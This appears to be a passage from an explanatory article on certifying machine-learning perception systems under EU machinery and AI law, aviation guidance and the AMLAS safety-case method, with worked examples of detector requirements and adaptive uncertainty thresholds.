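The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers factory robots and the devices that stop a machine when someone comes too close. Its requirements are general. Harmonised standards supply the technical details, and manufacturers who follow them are presumed to comply with the regulation. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) explain how this works for a learned model that detects people near a machine.

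An independent body must assess any model that continues to learn during use. A model frozen before sale, as most perception models are today, may still need independent assessment when no harmonised standard covers the product.

The answer also determines whether the EU AI Act treats the model as high-risk. As the two laws stood in 2025, such a system was high-risk if it was a safety component and needed an independent assessment. The same camera system could therefore go from high-risk to low-risk solely because a standards committee had finished its work. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, so a manufacturer should check the classification against the current text.

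For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the Act requires measures that reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". It gives no number and no method for judging this. A manufacturer could use an ALARP calculation as part of its reasoning, but the Act also calls for reducing risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than "reasonably practicable", because an improvement can be feasible and still cost grossly more than it is worth. The duty also covers each hazard separately, so an acceptable overall risk would not make up for an unacceptable risk to people near the blade.

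These direct duties do not cover most perception systems on roads, railways and aircraft. The Act leaves those systems to sector-specific laws, and EU lawmakers must take its high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

The Machinery Regulation does not mention adaptive uncertainty thresholds, but factories already vary a safeguard with the danger when they set protective distances according to a robot's speed. Manufacturers still lack an accepted way to prove that a learned model's u is low enough. Wolny and colleagues report that safety cases are rare in this industry and that even a carefully structured one may not convince the assessing body. A manufacturer might do better to let a conventional scanner enforce the minimum distance and use the learned model only to add caution.

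### Aircraft

In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on how severe the consequences are. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and a major failure less than about once in 100,000. Like integrity levels, these limits don't change during operation.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Under the guidance, developers define a model's permitted operating conditions and monitor whether the model stays within them. An adaptive threshold could use the same monitoring, but its designers would still face the objection from Fenn and colleagues that such a threshold reduces margins kept for unforeseen conditions.

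ED-324, an industry standard for certifying AI in aircraft, was due at the end of 2024 but had not appeared by January 2025, according to Thomas and Conrad. They also describe an alternative to detailed standards, in which the applicant argues for three general properties: intent, correctness and innocuity (the absence of unacceptable side effects). This would leave more room for a new kind of threshold, but the applicant would have to show that switching between thresholds has no dangerous effect under any foreseeable conditions. That is hard when the switch depends on perception.

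### Writing the threshold into a safety case

Safety cases are central to the UN rules and to ISO/PAS 8800, and they have a long history on railways. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present a method called AMLAS for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned model. They illustrate it with a stop-sign detector that has to meet three requirements:

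- It detects a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is on the planned path within 80 metres.
- It reports a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

If testers average the percentage of frames over all signs, a detector could meet the 95% requirement by recognising 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never recognising the twentieth, and the vehicle would drive straight past that sign. At ten frames a second, the 1% limit would allow a false sign every ten seconds. If the planner stops the vehicle only after detecting a sign in three consecutive frames, and the errors are independent, the vehicle would stop for no reason about once every 28 hours. It would do so more often if the errors came in runs.

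Paterson and colleagues translate their requirements into a minimum score for average precision, a standard measure of detector performance, and apply it across different levels of rain, fog and glare. Average precision is not a bound on u. An adaptive threshold would need its own requirement, and the safety case could record it in the six AMLAS stages like this:

| Stage | Record for a vehicle with two thresholds |
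|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Where the vehicle drives, and how much harm a missed pedestrian could cause in each kind of place |
| 2. Requirements | A threshold of 1 in 20,000 at walking pace and 1 in 10 million elsewhere, with the calculation and the source of every input |
| 3. Data | Reasons to believe that the test data represent each situation, including rare ones such as fog |
| 4. Learning | Each improvement that the developers tried, its cost and its effect on dangerous errors |
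| 5. Verification | Upper bounds on u, on the miss rate and on how often the system mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one |
| 6. Deployment | The assumptions behind the looser threshold, such as a working speed limiter, and what the vehicle does if one fails |

The fourth row mainly supports the ALARP argument, and the fifth shows whether the model meets its fixed target.

The last stage continues after launch. Paterson and colleagues recommend monitoring the model while it runs, switching to another component or mode if it stops meeting its requirements, and checking whether those requirements are still right. In one medical application of AMLAS, a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, the team found a new hazard once the system was in use and revised its original hazard analysis. A vehicle operator would have to do the same if, for example, a quiet street began to host a weekly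 market, because the harm assumed for that street would be too low.

Wolny and colleagues acknowledge that there is little experimental evidence that safety cases make systems safer. They also report the criticism that, in AMLAS, a claim of "sufficient" safety rests on claims of sufficient data and a sufficiently correct model, which depend on each other. A numerical threshold gives reviewers something more definite to check, such as whether about 60,000 independent error-free tests support a bound of 1 in 20,000. They still have to judge whether the test conditions resemble those in which the vehicle will use the looser threshold.
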